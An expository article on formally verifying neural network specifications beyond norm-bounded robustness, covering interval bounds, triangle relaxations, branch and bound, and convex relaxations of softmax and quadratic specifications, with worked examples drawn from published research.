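# Verifying neural network specifications beyond norm-bounded input robustness

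## What does it mean to verify a specification of a neural network?

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically how the trained network behaves on every input in a given set. Testing counts the network's mistakes on a sample of new inputs, whereas a proof also covers the inputs nobody tried, of which there are usually infinitely many. The field grew out of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. Much of its urgency comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets them wrong. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a post for the AI company DeepMind, shows a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, the classifier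 labels the photograph "race car", again with more than 99% confidence.

Most proofs about networks have therefore concerned a single property, norm-bounded robustness, which means that the classifier's label does not change when the input moves by at most a fixed distance. Other properties are also worth proving. For example, a network that simulates a pendulum with friction should never add energy to it. It may be acceptable for a self-driving car's vision system to mistake a dog for a cat, but it should not mistake a tree for another car. From 2018, researchers at DeepMind tried to prove such properties with methods that already worked for robustness, mainly convex relaxation. This method replaces a set that is hard to search with a larger, simpler set that contains it, then searches the larger one.

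### Networks, input sets and specifications

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies a simple function, the activation function, to every entry. With $x_0 = x$ for the input and $x_K = y$ for the output, layer $k$ computes

$$x_{k+1} = g_k(W_k x_k + b_k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1.$$

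Each entry of a layer is a neuron. The most common activation function in this literature is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a classifier, the output $y$ contains one raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, without changing which label scores highest.

A specification is a relation between the network's inputs and outputs that must hold for every input in some set. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, write it as

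$$F(x, y) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{in}}, \; y = f(x),$$

where $f$ is the network and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{in}}$ is the input set. A positive value of $F$ means a violation, and its size shows how bad the violation is.

Finding the right $F$ can be the harder part of verification. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would hardly need a network. So verifiers work on partial properties that people can state. The set of "all reasonable photographs" is also hard to define, so Qin and colleagues settle for a small box around each test example $x^{\text{nom}}$, containing every input that differs from it by at most $\delta$ in each coordinate. This assumes that inputs very close to a genuine example are themselves reasonable.

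Norm-bounded robustness fits this form with an especially simple $F$. Suppose the true label is $i$ and some wrong label is $j$. The classifier does not switch from $i$ to $j$ as long as

$$F(x, y) = y_j - y_i \le 0$$

throughout the box. This is a linear function of the logits, $c^\top y + d$, where $c$ has $+1$ in position $j$, $-1$ in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $d = 0$. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such inequalities, one per wrong label, and a verifier can check them separately. The softmax never enters, since it preserves the order of the logits. That convenience disappears once a specification concerns the probabilities themselves.

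### Searching for the largest violation

Verifying a specification means determining how large the violation $F$ can get over the input set. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) poses this as an optimisation problem, maximising $F$ subject to the equations of the layers. If the maximum is at or below zero, the specification holds. Otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

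Falsification gives a lower bound on this maximum by searching for an input with a high value of $F$. The search starts at a point in the box and repeatedly steps along the gradient of $F$ with respect to the input, moving back to the nearest point of the box whenever a step leaves it. Finding an input with $F > 0$ proves that the specification is violated, but failing to find one does not prove that it holds, because $F$ has many local maxima and the search may stop at a low one. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small convolutional network on an image of an eight, taking 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starts within a radius of 0.1 on pixels scaled between 0 and 1. The attack found no image that the network misclassified, but exhaustive search found one within the same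 radius that the network labels a two.

The other way is to compute an upper bound on the maximum, a number that $F$ cannot exceed. If this bound is at or below zero, the specification holds. A verifier of this kind is sound, meaning that its proofs are never wrong. It is also incomplete, meaning that it may fail to prove a true specification, because the bound can be positive even when the true maximum is negative. A complete verifier always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time.

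A proof that an algorithm is sound does not guarantee that its implementation is. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove that their procedure for ReLU networks is sound and complete. They acknowledge that their implementation loses this guarantee because it uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. As a precaution, they measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded $10^{-6}$.

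Falsification and incomplete verification together bracket the quantity that one actually wants, the share of test examples for which the specification is true. Qin and colleagues define the verification bound as the share of examples for which the verifier finds a proof, and the adversarial bound as the share for which falsification finds no counterexample. An attack cannot succeed on an example with a valid proof, so

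$$\text{verification bound} \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; \text{adversarial bound}.$$

Suppose a verifier proves the specification for 700 of 1,000 test images and an attack breaks it for 200. The specification then holds for between 70% and 80% of the images, and the remaining 100 images are undecided. This ten-point gap is the usual measure of how often an incomplete verifier fails to prove a specification that holds, since finding the exact share takes too much computation. The gap overstates these failures if the attack is weak, because some of the undecided images may have counterexamples that the attack missed.

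### Why the exact answer is expensive

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large cases. Katz and colleagues argue this through 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three literals to be true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU then handles a clause:

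$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if any of the three literals is 1, and 0 otherwise. Add up the results for $n$ clauses, and the network's output reaches $n$ exactly when every clause holds. To prove that the output always stays below $n$ is to prove that the clauses have no solution, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

But a network's inputs are real numbers, and the original proof handled them incorrectly. Katz and colleagues tried to force each input $x$ between 0 and 1 to be close to 0 or 1 by adding neurons that compute $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ for a tiny $\epsilon$ and requiring the result to be between 0 and $\epsilon$. However, $x = 0.5$ also meets this requirement, because the expression is 0 there. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, fixed this error and a second gap in the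 proof. The problem remains NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of combinations of positive and negative ReLU inputs, which can reach $2^{300}$ for 300 ReLUs. Once a combination is fixed, the whole network becomes linear and a linear program answers the question quickly. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the robustness problem for a network with $n$ hidden neurons to within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$. This worst-case result leaves open how good a quickly computed bound can be on the networks people actually train. Incomplete verifiers depend on such bounds being good enough in practice.

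### A three-neuron network by hand

Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers. It has three ReLU neurons,

$$A = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad B = \max(0, x_2), \quad C = \max(0, -x_2),$$

and the output $y = A + B - C$. Since $B - C$ is always $x_2$, the output is $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Let both inputs range over $[-1, 1]$. The true maximum of $y$ is then 1, which makes it easy to see how far off each method is.

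Interval bound propagation is the method that needs the least computation. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. For a linear step, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre and radius. The centres go through the layer as usual, and the radii are multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. Here every input has centre 0 and radius 1, so $x_1 - x_2$ has centre 0 and radius $1 + 1 = 2$. For an increasing function such as the ReLU, the method applies the function to both limits.

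| Neuron | Value before the ReLU | Interval before | Interval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $B$ | $x_2$ | $[-1, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ |
| $C$ | $-x_2$ | $[-1, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ |

The largest output that these limits allow is $2 + 1 - 0 = 3$, three times the true maximum, because the intervals do not capture how the neurons depend on one another. $A = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$ and $B = 1$ requires $x_2 = 1$, so no input gives both.

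The triangle relaxation, which Ehlers (2017) introduced in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, keeps part of that record. Take a ReLU with input $z$ between a lower limit $l < 0$ and an upper limit $u > 0$. Its graph is a bent line, which is awkward to optimise over. Ehlers replaces it by the triangle that three straight lines enclose:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

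Every true pair $(z, h)$ lies in the triangle, so a bound over the triangle is also valid for the network. The limits $l$ and $u$ can come from interval arithmetic, as they do here. If $l \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$, the ReLU is linear between $l$ and $u$ and needs no relaxation.

For neuron $A$ the sloping upper edge gives $A \le (x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$, and for $B$ it gives $B \le (x_2 + 1)/2$. For $C$, which enters with a minus sign, the useful edge is $C \ge 0$. Adding up,

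$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_2}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \;=\; \frac{x_1}{2} + \frac{3}{2} \;\le\; 2.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which does not happen with interval bounds, and the bound drops from 3 to 2, halving the excess over the true maximum. For the specification $y \le 2.5$, we have $F = y - 2.5$. Interval bounds give $F \le 0.5$, which proves nothing, while the triangle bound gives $F \le -0.5$, which proves the specification. The tighter specification $y \le 1.25$ is also true, but with $F = y - 1.25$ the triangle bound gives only $F \le 0.75$, and falsification cannot find a counterexample because none exists. Such an example falls into the gap between the two bounds.

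Branch and bound closes such gaps by splitting the problem into cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe it as the backbone of several advanced verification tools. The method picks a ReLU and treats the inputs that make it active separately from those that make it inactive, so the ReLU is linear in each case. Splitting on $A$ gives two cases. If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $A = 0$ and the triangles for $B$ and $C$ give $y \le 1$. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the bound is 1.5, still too weak to prove 1.25. A second split, on the sign of $x_2$, fixes $B$, and $C$ is then fixed too. Both halves reduce to $y = x_1 \le 1$, which completes the proof. The proof needed only three cases, although three ReLUs allow eight combinations in principle. In the worst case, splitting continues until every ReLU is fixed, so the method is complete but can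 take exponentially long.

The gain from using triangles instead of intervals varies between networks. A running example in *Reluplex* has two ReLUs and the output $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, which is $|x|$. *Reluplex* describes the output as identical to the input, but this is true only for $x \ge 0$. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, intervals give an upper bound of 2 on the output, while triangles give $(x+1)/2 + (1-x)/2 = 1$, which is the exact maximum.

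Interval bounds are loose, but they are still used because they take about as much computation as running the network twice, whereas the triangles require solving a linear program with variables for every neuron. Gowal and colleagues also found that training a network against its own interval bounds makes those bounds fairly tight. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a perturbation radius of 0.3, this training reduced the share of test images without a robustness proof to 8.05%, from a previous best of 19.32%.

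### Other properties from the start

Robustness dominates the literature, but early verifiers also checked other properties. The main experiments in *Reluplex* concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks of 300 ReLUs each. The inputs are physical quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

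Katz and colleagues tested ten properties besides robustness. The first is that when an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower than one's own aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500. In the notation above, $F = y_{\text{COC}} - 1500$. This function is linear, as in robustness, but the input set is a range of encounters with no test example at its centre. The solver proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four, taking about four and a half days of computing in total. Another property, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, held for all 42 networks to which it applied.

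The second property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder, was false for 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the problem was in the specification, not the networks. The eighth property, on what may follow a "weak left", also had a counterexample, which revealed an inconsistency with the lookup table that the researchers planned to remove by retraining. The deepest nesting of case splits they report is 69 out of a possible 300, so these networks did not reach the theoretical worst case, though they are tiny compared with image classifiers.

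In a March 2019 post, DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group made properties of this sort part of a wider research programme. Kohli and colleagues define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. They name three technical challenges, which are testing efficiently whether a model meets its specifications, training models to meet them, and proving that they do. They warn that adversarial testing tends to overestimate how consistent a model is, which is the right-hand half of the inequality above. They also wanted learned methods of evaluation and verification, public tools for engineers, specifications that matter directly in the real world, and systems that can learn specifications from human feedback when nobody can state them precisely.

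The post cites Qin and colleagues as an example of verification beyond adversarial robustness. They keep the relaxed network, including its triangles, and let $F$ be nonlinear as long as it belongs to a class they call convex-relaxable. For such an $F$, one can efficiently compute a convex set that encloses all its possible values, much as the triangle encloses the ReLU.

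## How can convex optimisation prove a nonlinear property?

A ReLU is easy to relax because it has a single input, so limits on that one number are enough to draw the triangle. Qin and colleagues note that nonlinear specifications lack this convenience, because they combine several neurons in one formula. In a classifier with the labels cat, dog and truck, the probability of "cat" is

$$P(\text{cat}) = \frac{e^{y_{\text{cat}}}}{e^{y_{\text{cat}}} + e^{y_{\text{dog}}} + e^{y_{\text{truck}}}},$$

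which changes when any one of the three logits changes. The energy of a simulated pendulum adds a multiple of its height to a multiple of its squared angular velocity. To check that a time step adds no energy, a verifier must compare this sum for the network's input with the same sum for its output. Verifiers for robustness never met such formulas, since their specifications are linear in the logits. For a nonlinear $F$, the verifier needs a relaxation of $F$ as well as relaxations of the activation functions.

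### Enclosing the specification in a convex set

The verifier first carries limits through the network, with interval bound propagation or a tighter method. This yields a box $\mathcal{S}_{\text{out}} = \{y : l_K \le y \le u_K\}$ that contains every output the network can produce on the input set. Now write $z$ for the value of $F$. The graph of $F$ over the two boxes is the set

$$\mathcal{T} = \{(x, y, z) : z = F(x, y),\; x \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{in}},\; y \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{out}}\}.$$

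If $F$ is curved, $\mathcal{T}$ is a curved surface that a solver cannot search reliably. Qin and colleagues call a specification convex-relaxable if an efficient procedure can turn $F$, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{out}}$ into a closed, bounded, convex set $\mathcal{C}$ that contains $\mathcal{T}$. In all their examples, the time to construct $\mathcal{C}$ grows at most quadratically with the number of inputs and outputs.

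This condition is mild. When $F$ is linear, $\mathcal{T}$ is flat and already convex, so $\mathcal{C}$ can equal $\mathcal{T}$ and the step loses nothing. Interval arithmetic gives lower and upper bounds on almost any formula, and the box between those bounds is also a valid $\mathcal{C}$. But this $\mathcal{C}$ proves the specification only if $F \le 0$ for every pair of points in the two boxes, whatever the network computes in between. Meeting the condition is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed, which depends on how closely $\mathcal{C}$ follows the graph of $F$.

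### The optimisation problem and why it gives a proof

With $\mathcal{C}$ in hand, the verifier solves one problem that covers the specification and the whole network:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & z \\
\text{subject to}\quad & (x_0, x_K, z) \in \mathcal{C}, \\
& x_{k+1} \in \text{Relax}(g_k)(W_k x_k + b_k), \quad k = 0, \dots, K-1, \\
& l_k \le x_k \le u_k, \quad k = 0, \dots, K.
\end{aligned}
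$$

Here $\text{Relax}(g_k)$ is the relaxed activation function, which is the triangle for a ReLU whose input can have either sign. The variables are $z$ and the values of all the neurons. The layer constraints exclude many of the pairs $(x, y)$ in $\mathcal{T}$ that the network never produces.

If the maximum is below zero, the specification holds for every input in the set. For any such input $x$, the real network's neuron values, together with $z = F(x, f(x))$, satisfy every constraint, because each relaxed set contains the true values. So $F(x, f(x))$ cannot exceed the maximum and must be negative. The proof that Qin and colleagues print mentions only $\mathcal{C}$, but it also needs the fact that the true neuron values satisfy the layer constraints, since $F$ may be positive at some pair in $\mathcal{T}$ that the network never produces.

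The problem is convex because the objective is linear and the constraints describe convex sets. Every local maximum is therefore global, so a solver does not get stuck at a lower local maximum, as falsification can. A positive maximum neither proves nor disproves the property, but the verifier can run the network on the $x_0$ part of the maximising point to check whether it is a counterexample.

### Exponentials and the softmax

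Suppose that each wrong label $j$ has a cost $d_j$, that the true label costs nothing, and that the expected cost must not exceed a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\sum_j d_j \, \frac{e^{y_j}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}} \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

Qin and colleagues use this form for classifiers that should make only mild mistakes. The denominator is always positive, so multiplying both sides by it keeps the inequality intact. Moving everything to the left gives

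$$F(x, y) = \sum_j (d_j - \epsilon)\, e^{y_j} \;\le\; 0.$$

$F$ is now a weighted sum of functions of one variable each, with no fraction. Its value is the excess cost multiplied by the sum of the exponentials, so its sign shows whether the cost exceeds the threshold, but its size is hard to interpret. The threshold $\epsilon$ must be a fixed number, because a variable $\epsilon$ would create products of two unknowns. Each run therefore tests only one threshold, and finding the smallest provable one takes several runs.

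Next, the verifier replaces each $e^{y_j}$ by a new variable $\alpha_j$ and confines it between two limits. The exponential curve bends upwards, so over an interval $[l, u]$ it lies below the chord, the straight line that joins its endpoints:

$$\alpha \;\le\; e^{l} + \frac{e^{u} - e^{l}}{u - l}\,(y - l).$$

For the lower limit, the curve itself would do, since the region above it is convex. To stay within linear programming, Qin and colleagues use tangents instead. The tangent at a point $\eta$ gives

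$$\alpha \;\ge\; e^{\eta}\,(1 + y - \eta),$$

and every tangent lies below the curve. Any finite number of them is therefore sound, and adding more makes the limit tighter.

The solver maximises $z = \sum_j (d_j - \epsilon)\,\alpha_j$. If $d_j > \epsilon$, the coefficient is positive, so the solver raises $\alpha_j$ to the chord, which lies above the true exponential everywhere except at the endpoints. If $d_j < \epsilon$, the coefficient is negative, so the solver lowers $\alpha_j$ to the tangents, which match the exponential except for a small error because there are finitely many of them. Apart from this error, the relaxation loses precision only on labels with $d_j > \epsilon$, which excludes the true label because its coefficient is $-\epsilon$.

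The size of the loss depends heavily on how widely the logit can vary. The gap between chord and curve is largest where the curve has the same slope as the chord, $s = (e^u - e^l)/(u - l)$, and there it equals $e^l + s(\ln s - l) - s$.

| Range of the logit | True exponential where the gap is largest | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| $[0, 1]$ | 1.72 | 0.21 |
| $[0, 2]$ | 3.19 | 1.52 |
| $[0, 3]$ | 6.36 | 6.41 |

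Widening the interval from $[0, 1]$ to $[0, 3]$ multiplies the largest gap between the exponential and its chord by about 30. Where the gap is largest, the chord overstates the exponential by 12% on $[0, 1]$ and by more than 100% on $[0, 3]$. Moving an interval upwards by a constant $c$ multiplies both the curve and the gap by $e^c$, so the relative error stays the same.

When the margin is small, the relaxation can fail to prove a true specification even on a narrow interval. Suppose there are two labels, the wrong one has cost 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The specification then requires the wrong label's probability to be at most one half, which is the same as $y_2 \le y_1$. Suppose also that the network's logits satisfy $y_1 = y_2 + 0.1$, with $y_2$ anywhere in $[0, 1]$. The specification is true, and the linear form proves it immediately because $y_2 - y_1 = -0.1$. The relaxed softmax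 form has the objective $0.5\,\alpha_2 - 0.5\,\alpha_1$, with $\alpha_2$ on the chord and $\alpha_1$ on the curve. Its maximum is about $+0.02$, near $y_2 = 0.44$, so the proof fails. It would succeed if $y_2 \le 0.5$ and $y_2 \ge 0.5$ were treated as separate cases.

Multiplying out the denominator is only one way to treat the softmax. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, bound each probability directly, so that it can appear in a specification as a variable of its own. Their upper bound starts from the logarithm,

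$$\ln P(1) = y_1 - \ln \sum_j e^{y_j}.$$

The sum on the right, known as log-sum-exp, is a convex function, so $\ln P(1)$ is concave and a convex solver can maximise it without relaxation. Only the last step, converting the logarithm back to a probability, needs a relaxation, and it uses a single chord rather than one per label. Wei and colleagues prove that this bound is at least as tight as the one that relaxes the sum of exponentials and then its reciprocal. In their simulations, the average gap was about half as large.

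Wei and colleagues also tested how much the choice of softmax bound affects proofs. Networks with self-attention, the core mechanism of transformers, have softmax functions in the middle, so errors in the bounds carry into later layers. For one such digit classifier with 98.2% accuracy, tested on 500 images with pixel changes of up to 5/256, robustness could be proved for 30.0% of the images with existing linear bounds and 71.6% with tangent planes to a log-sum-exp bound. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the share rose only from 45.0% to at most 47.2% at a perturbation of 0.1. Using the curved bounds directly instead of tangent planes takes longer. In a separate experiment on ensembles of five digit classifiers, the average time per image rose from 10.9 to about 92 seconds, though Wei and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and caution against drawing strong conclusions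 from the timings.

### Squares and products

Quadratic specifications cover energies, squared distances and anything else built from squares and products of inputs and outputs. Collect the constant 1, the inputs and the outputs in one list $\alpha = (1, x, y)$. Every quadratic formula can then take the form

$$F(x, y) = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\, \alpha_i \alpha_j$$

for some fixed matrix $Q$. The 1 in the list takes care of linear terms, since $1 \cdot x_i = x_i$. Qin and colleagues introduce a matrix $X$ whose entry $X_{ij}$ stands for the product $\alpha_i \alpha_j$. In terms of $X$, the specification is linear, $z = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij} X_{ij}$, and all the difficulty has moved into the equation $X_{ij} = \alpha_i \alpha_j$. The verifier then relaxes that equation.

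For a product of two different quantities, the limits $l_i \le \alpha_i \le u_i$ and $l_j \le \alpha_j \le u_j$ supply what is needed. Both $\alpha_i - l_i$ and $\alpha_j - l_j$ are at least zero, so their product is too. Expanding $(\alpha_i - l_i)(\alpha_j - l_j) \ge 0$ and writing $X_{ij}$ for $\alpha_i \alpha_j$ gives the first of four linear inequalities. The other three come from the other pairings of limits:

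$$
\begin{aligned}
X_{ij} &\ge l_j \alpha_i + l_i \alpha_j - l_i l_j, \\
X_{ij} &\ge u_j \alpha_i + u_i \alpha_j - u_i u_j, \\
X_{ij} &\le l_j \alpha_i + u_i \alpha_j - u_i l_j, \\
X_{ij} &\le u_j \alpha_i + l_i \alpha_j - l_i u_j.
\end{aligned}
$$

These are the McCormick inequalities, from *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs* (McCormick, 1976). For a single product over a box, no convex relaxation can be tighter, as *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) notes in its work on setting prices. The error is largest in the middle of the box, where it equals $(u_i - l_i)(u_j - l_j)/4$. If both quantities range over $[-1, 1]$ and both are 0, the true product is 0, but the inequalities allow any value from $-1$ to 1. The error disappears when either interval shrinks to a point.

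Squares lie on the diagonal of $X$ and get their own limits, because the square is a convex function like the exponential:

$$\alpha_i^2 \;\le\; X_{ii} \;\le\; (l_i + u_i)\,\alpha_i - l_i u_i.$$

The upper limit is again a chord, which exceeds the true square by $(u_i - \alpha_i)(\alpha_i - l_i)$, at most $(u_i - l_i)^2/4$. As with the exponential, only squares with positive coefficients lose precision, because the solver pushes the others down to the exact curve. In an energy specification, the squares that describe the network's output have positive coefficients and those that describe its input have negative ones, so only the output squares lose precision.

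Qin and colleagues illustrate the relaxation with a toy specification that involves no network, $x^2 - y^2 \le 4$, where $x$ ranges over $[-10, 10]$ and $y$ over $[-9, 9]$. Chords over intervals centred on zero are flat, so the relaxation replaces $x^2$ and $y^2$ with variables $X$ and $Y$ that satisfy $x^2 \le X \le 100$ and $y^2 \le Y \le 81$. A point $(x, y)$ passes the relaxed test if some permitted $X$ and $Y$ give $X - Y \le 4$. The difference is smallest when $X = x^2$ and $Y = 81$, so the test reduces to $x^2 \le 85$. The relaxed region is therefore a box, with $x$ between about $-9.22$ and $9.22$ and $y$ between $-9$ and $9$. The true region lies between the two branches of a hyperbola. It reaches all four corners of the box but is only 4 wide at $y = 0$, and about 45% of the box lies outside it. When Qin and colleagues kept the range of $y$ fixed and widened that of $x$, this share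 grew roughly in proportion to the range of $x$ until the two ranges were equal.

The toy set understates the problem for verification, where the network ties $x$ and $y$ together. If a network copies its input, so that $y = x$, with $x$ in $[-9, 9]$, then $x^2 - y^2$ is always 0 and the specification is true. But the relaxation allows $x = y = 0$ with $X = 81$ and $Y = 0$, which gives $z = 81$, because it enforces $y = x$ without requiring $X = Y$. On a narrower interval $[l, u]$, the chord is closer to the curve and the largest $z$ falls to $(u - l)^2/4$, which is at most 4 once the interval is no wider than 4. This is one reason small boxes around test examples are much easier to verify than large input sets.

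The three-neuron network from Bollig's notes, whose output is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, shows the whole method at work. Let both inputs range over $[-1, 1]$ and take the specification $y^2 \le x_1^2 + 4$, so that $F = y^2 - x_1^2 - 4$. Its true maximum is $-3$. The triangles limit the output to $[-1, 2]$, and the chord over that interval gives $Y \le y + 2$. The term $-x_1^2$ needs no relaxation. The triangles also give $y \le x_1/2 + 3/2$, so

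$$z \;\le\; \left(\frac{x_1}{2} + \frac{3}{2}\right) + 2 - x_1^2 - 4 \;=\; \frac{x_1}{2} - x_1^2 - \frac{1}{2} \;\le\; -\frac{7}{16},$$

and the specification is proved. Interval bound propagation limits the output only to $[-1, 3]$. The chord over this wider interval is $Y \le 2y + 3$, and the same calculation ends at $z \le 2.25$, which proves nothing. The network, the specification and the triangle constraints are identical in both cases. The only difference is the output interval over which the verifier drew the chord.

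Some specifications need both kinds of relaxation. The entropy of a classifier's probabilities, for example, contains products of a logit and an exponential. Qin and colleagues first bound the exponentials with chords, then treat the new variables as entries of $\alpha$ and relax their products. The errors accumulate because the intervals for the exponentials are often wide.

### The semidefinite constraint

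The McCormick inequalities treat each product separately, although the products in a specification often share factors. For example, if $a$, $b$ and $c$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, the inequalities give an upper bound of 3 on $-(ab + bc + ca)$, because they allow all three products to be $-1$ at $a = b = c = 0$. But three numbers cannot all have opposite signs to one another, and the true maximum is 1.

*Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, Dey and colleagues, 2015) measures how loose the McCormick bounds can become by comparing the distance between the upper and lower bounds with the same distance for the tightest possible convex relaxation. For a sum of the products of all pairs of $n$ variables, with random coefficients of $+1$ or $-1$, the ratio at the centre of the box is at least $\sqrt{n}/4$ with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The ratio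 never exceeds $600\sqrt{n}$ for any such sum. In a graph with a point for each variable and a line for each product, the McCormick inequalities are as tight as possible if and only if every closed loop has an even number of positive coefficients and an even number of negative ones. They are therefore as tight as possible when the graph has no loops. The example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ fails this condition because it is a loop of three negative coefficients.

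A semidefinite constraint links the products to one another. It requires that

$$X - \alpha\alpha^\top \succeq 0,$$

which means that $v^\top X v \ge (v^\top \alpha)^2$ for every list of weights $v$. The true matrix satisfies this with equality, so the constraint is sound. Its effect shows up in the same example. With weights of 1 on $a$, $b$ and $c$, the constraint says that the sum of all nine entries of the matrix for these variables is at least zero. The three diagonal entries are at most 1 each, so $ab + bc + ca$ cannot be below $-1.5$. The bound on the specification falls from 3 to 1.5, against a true value of 1.

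Optimisation researchers call this construction the reformulation-linearization technique (RLT). *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023) describes both versions for quadratic functions over a box, one with the McCormick inequalities alone and one with the semidefinite constraint added. *Tight semidefinite programming relaxations for sparse box-constrained quadratic programs* (2026) proposes a new way to combine the two kinds of constraint and reports that existing extensions of RLT to continuous variables give strong relaxations but typically not the tightest convex set.

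Qin and colleagues found that adding the semidefinite constraint on their pendulum model let them verify 0.9% more test points at perturbation radii up to 0.02 and 4.8% more at larger radii, up to 0.06. They conclude that the relaxation without this constraint, which takes less computation, is often sufficient when the input set is small. Even this modest gain is puzzling, because the pendulum's energy contains a square but no products of different quantities, so the off-diagonal entries of $X$ do not affect $z$. Setting them to their true values $\alpha_i \alpha_j$ leaves $X - \alpha\alpha^\top$ with non-negative numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix is always positive semidefinite, so adding the constraint to the relaxation as they state it should not change the maximum. The difference may come from the solver or from how the implementation approximated the curve $\alpha_i^2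 \le X_{ii}$.

### What the computation costs

For softmax specifications all the constraints are linear, and Qin and colleagues solved them with GLOP, a linear-programming solver. This took about 3 to 10 seconds per test example on a desktop machine for their largest network, which has four convolutional layers, three linear layers and 860,000 parameters. For the energy specification they used the semidefinite constraint and CVXPY, a general convex optimisation toolkit, which was much slower. They ran it on a network with two linear layers and 120 parameters.

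They describe the semidefinite version as scaling quadratically with the number of inputs and outputs, which is how fast the matrix $X$ grows, but solving the problem takes far more time and memory than storing the matrix. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, report that standard interior-point solvers need $O(n^6)$ time and $O(n^4)$ memory, where $n$ is the number of neurons represented in the matrix. For a network with 10,000 neurons, they estimate the memory at about 10 petabytes.

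In their formulation, $n$ counts every neuron, because they include the layers in the product matrix as well. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$ satisfies three conditions:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h\,(h - z) \le 0.$$

The first two conditions make the product in the third at least zero, so the product must be exactly zero, and $h$ equals either 0 or $z$. The third condition is quadratic and relates the squares of one layer's values to their products with the previous layer's values, which is the kind of link the copying network lacked.

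Dathathri and colleagues save computation and memory by not solving the problem exactly. They attach a non-negative weight, called a dual variable, to each constraint and add the weighted slack of the constraints to the objective. A real run of the network satisfies every constraint, so the added terms are at least zero. The maximum of the new objective is therefore an upper bound on the violation for any choice of weights, and the solver can stop at any time with a valid bound. Better weights make the bound tighter. They turn the search for good weights into a problem about the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that they never have to write out. Each step takes about as much work as a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network, and memory grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

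The semidefinite method was tested on networks trained without regard for verification. For a convolutional digit classifier with about 10,000 neurons, trained only to resist attacks, the linear program with triangles proved robustness at a radius of 0.1 for 0.4% of 500 test images. The semidefinite method proved it for 87.8%, while attacks failed on 95.2%. For a similar classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the proved share at a radius of 2/255 rose from 5.8% to 39.6%, while attacks failed on 53.0%. These specifications are linear, so the whole gain comes from relaxing the layers more tightly. For a nonlinear specification on an ordinary network, a tight relaxation of $F$ would help little if the layers were relaxed as loosely as in the linear program.

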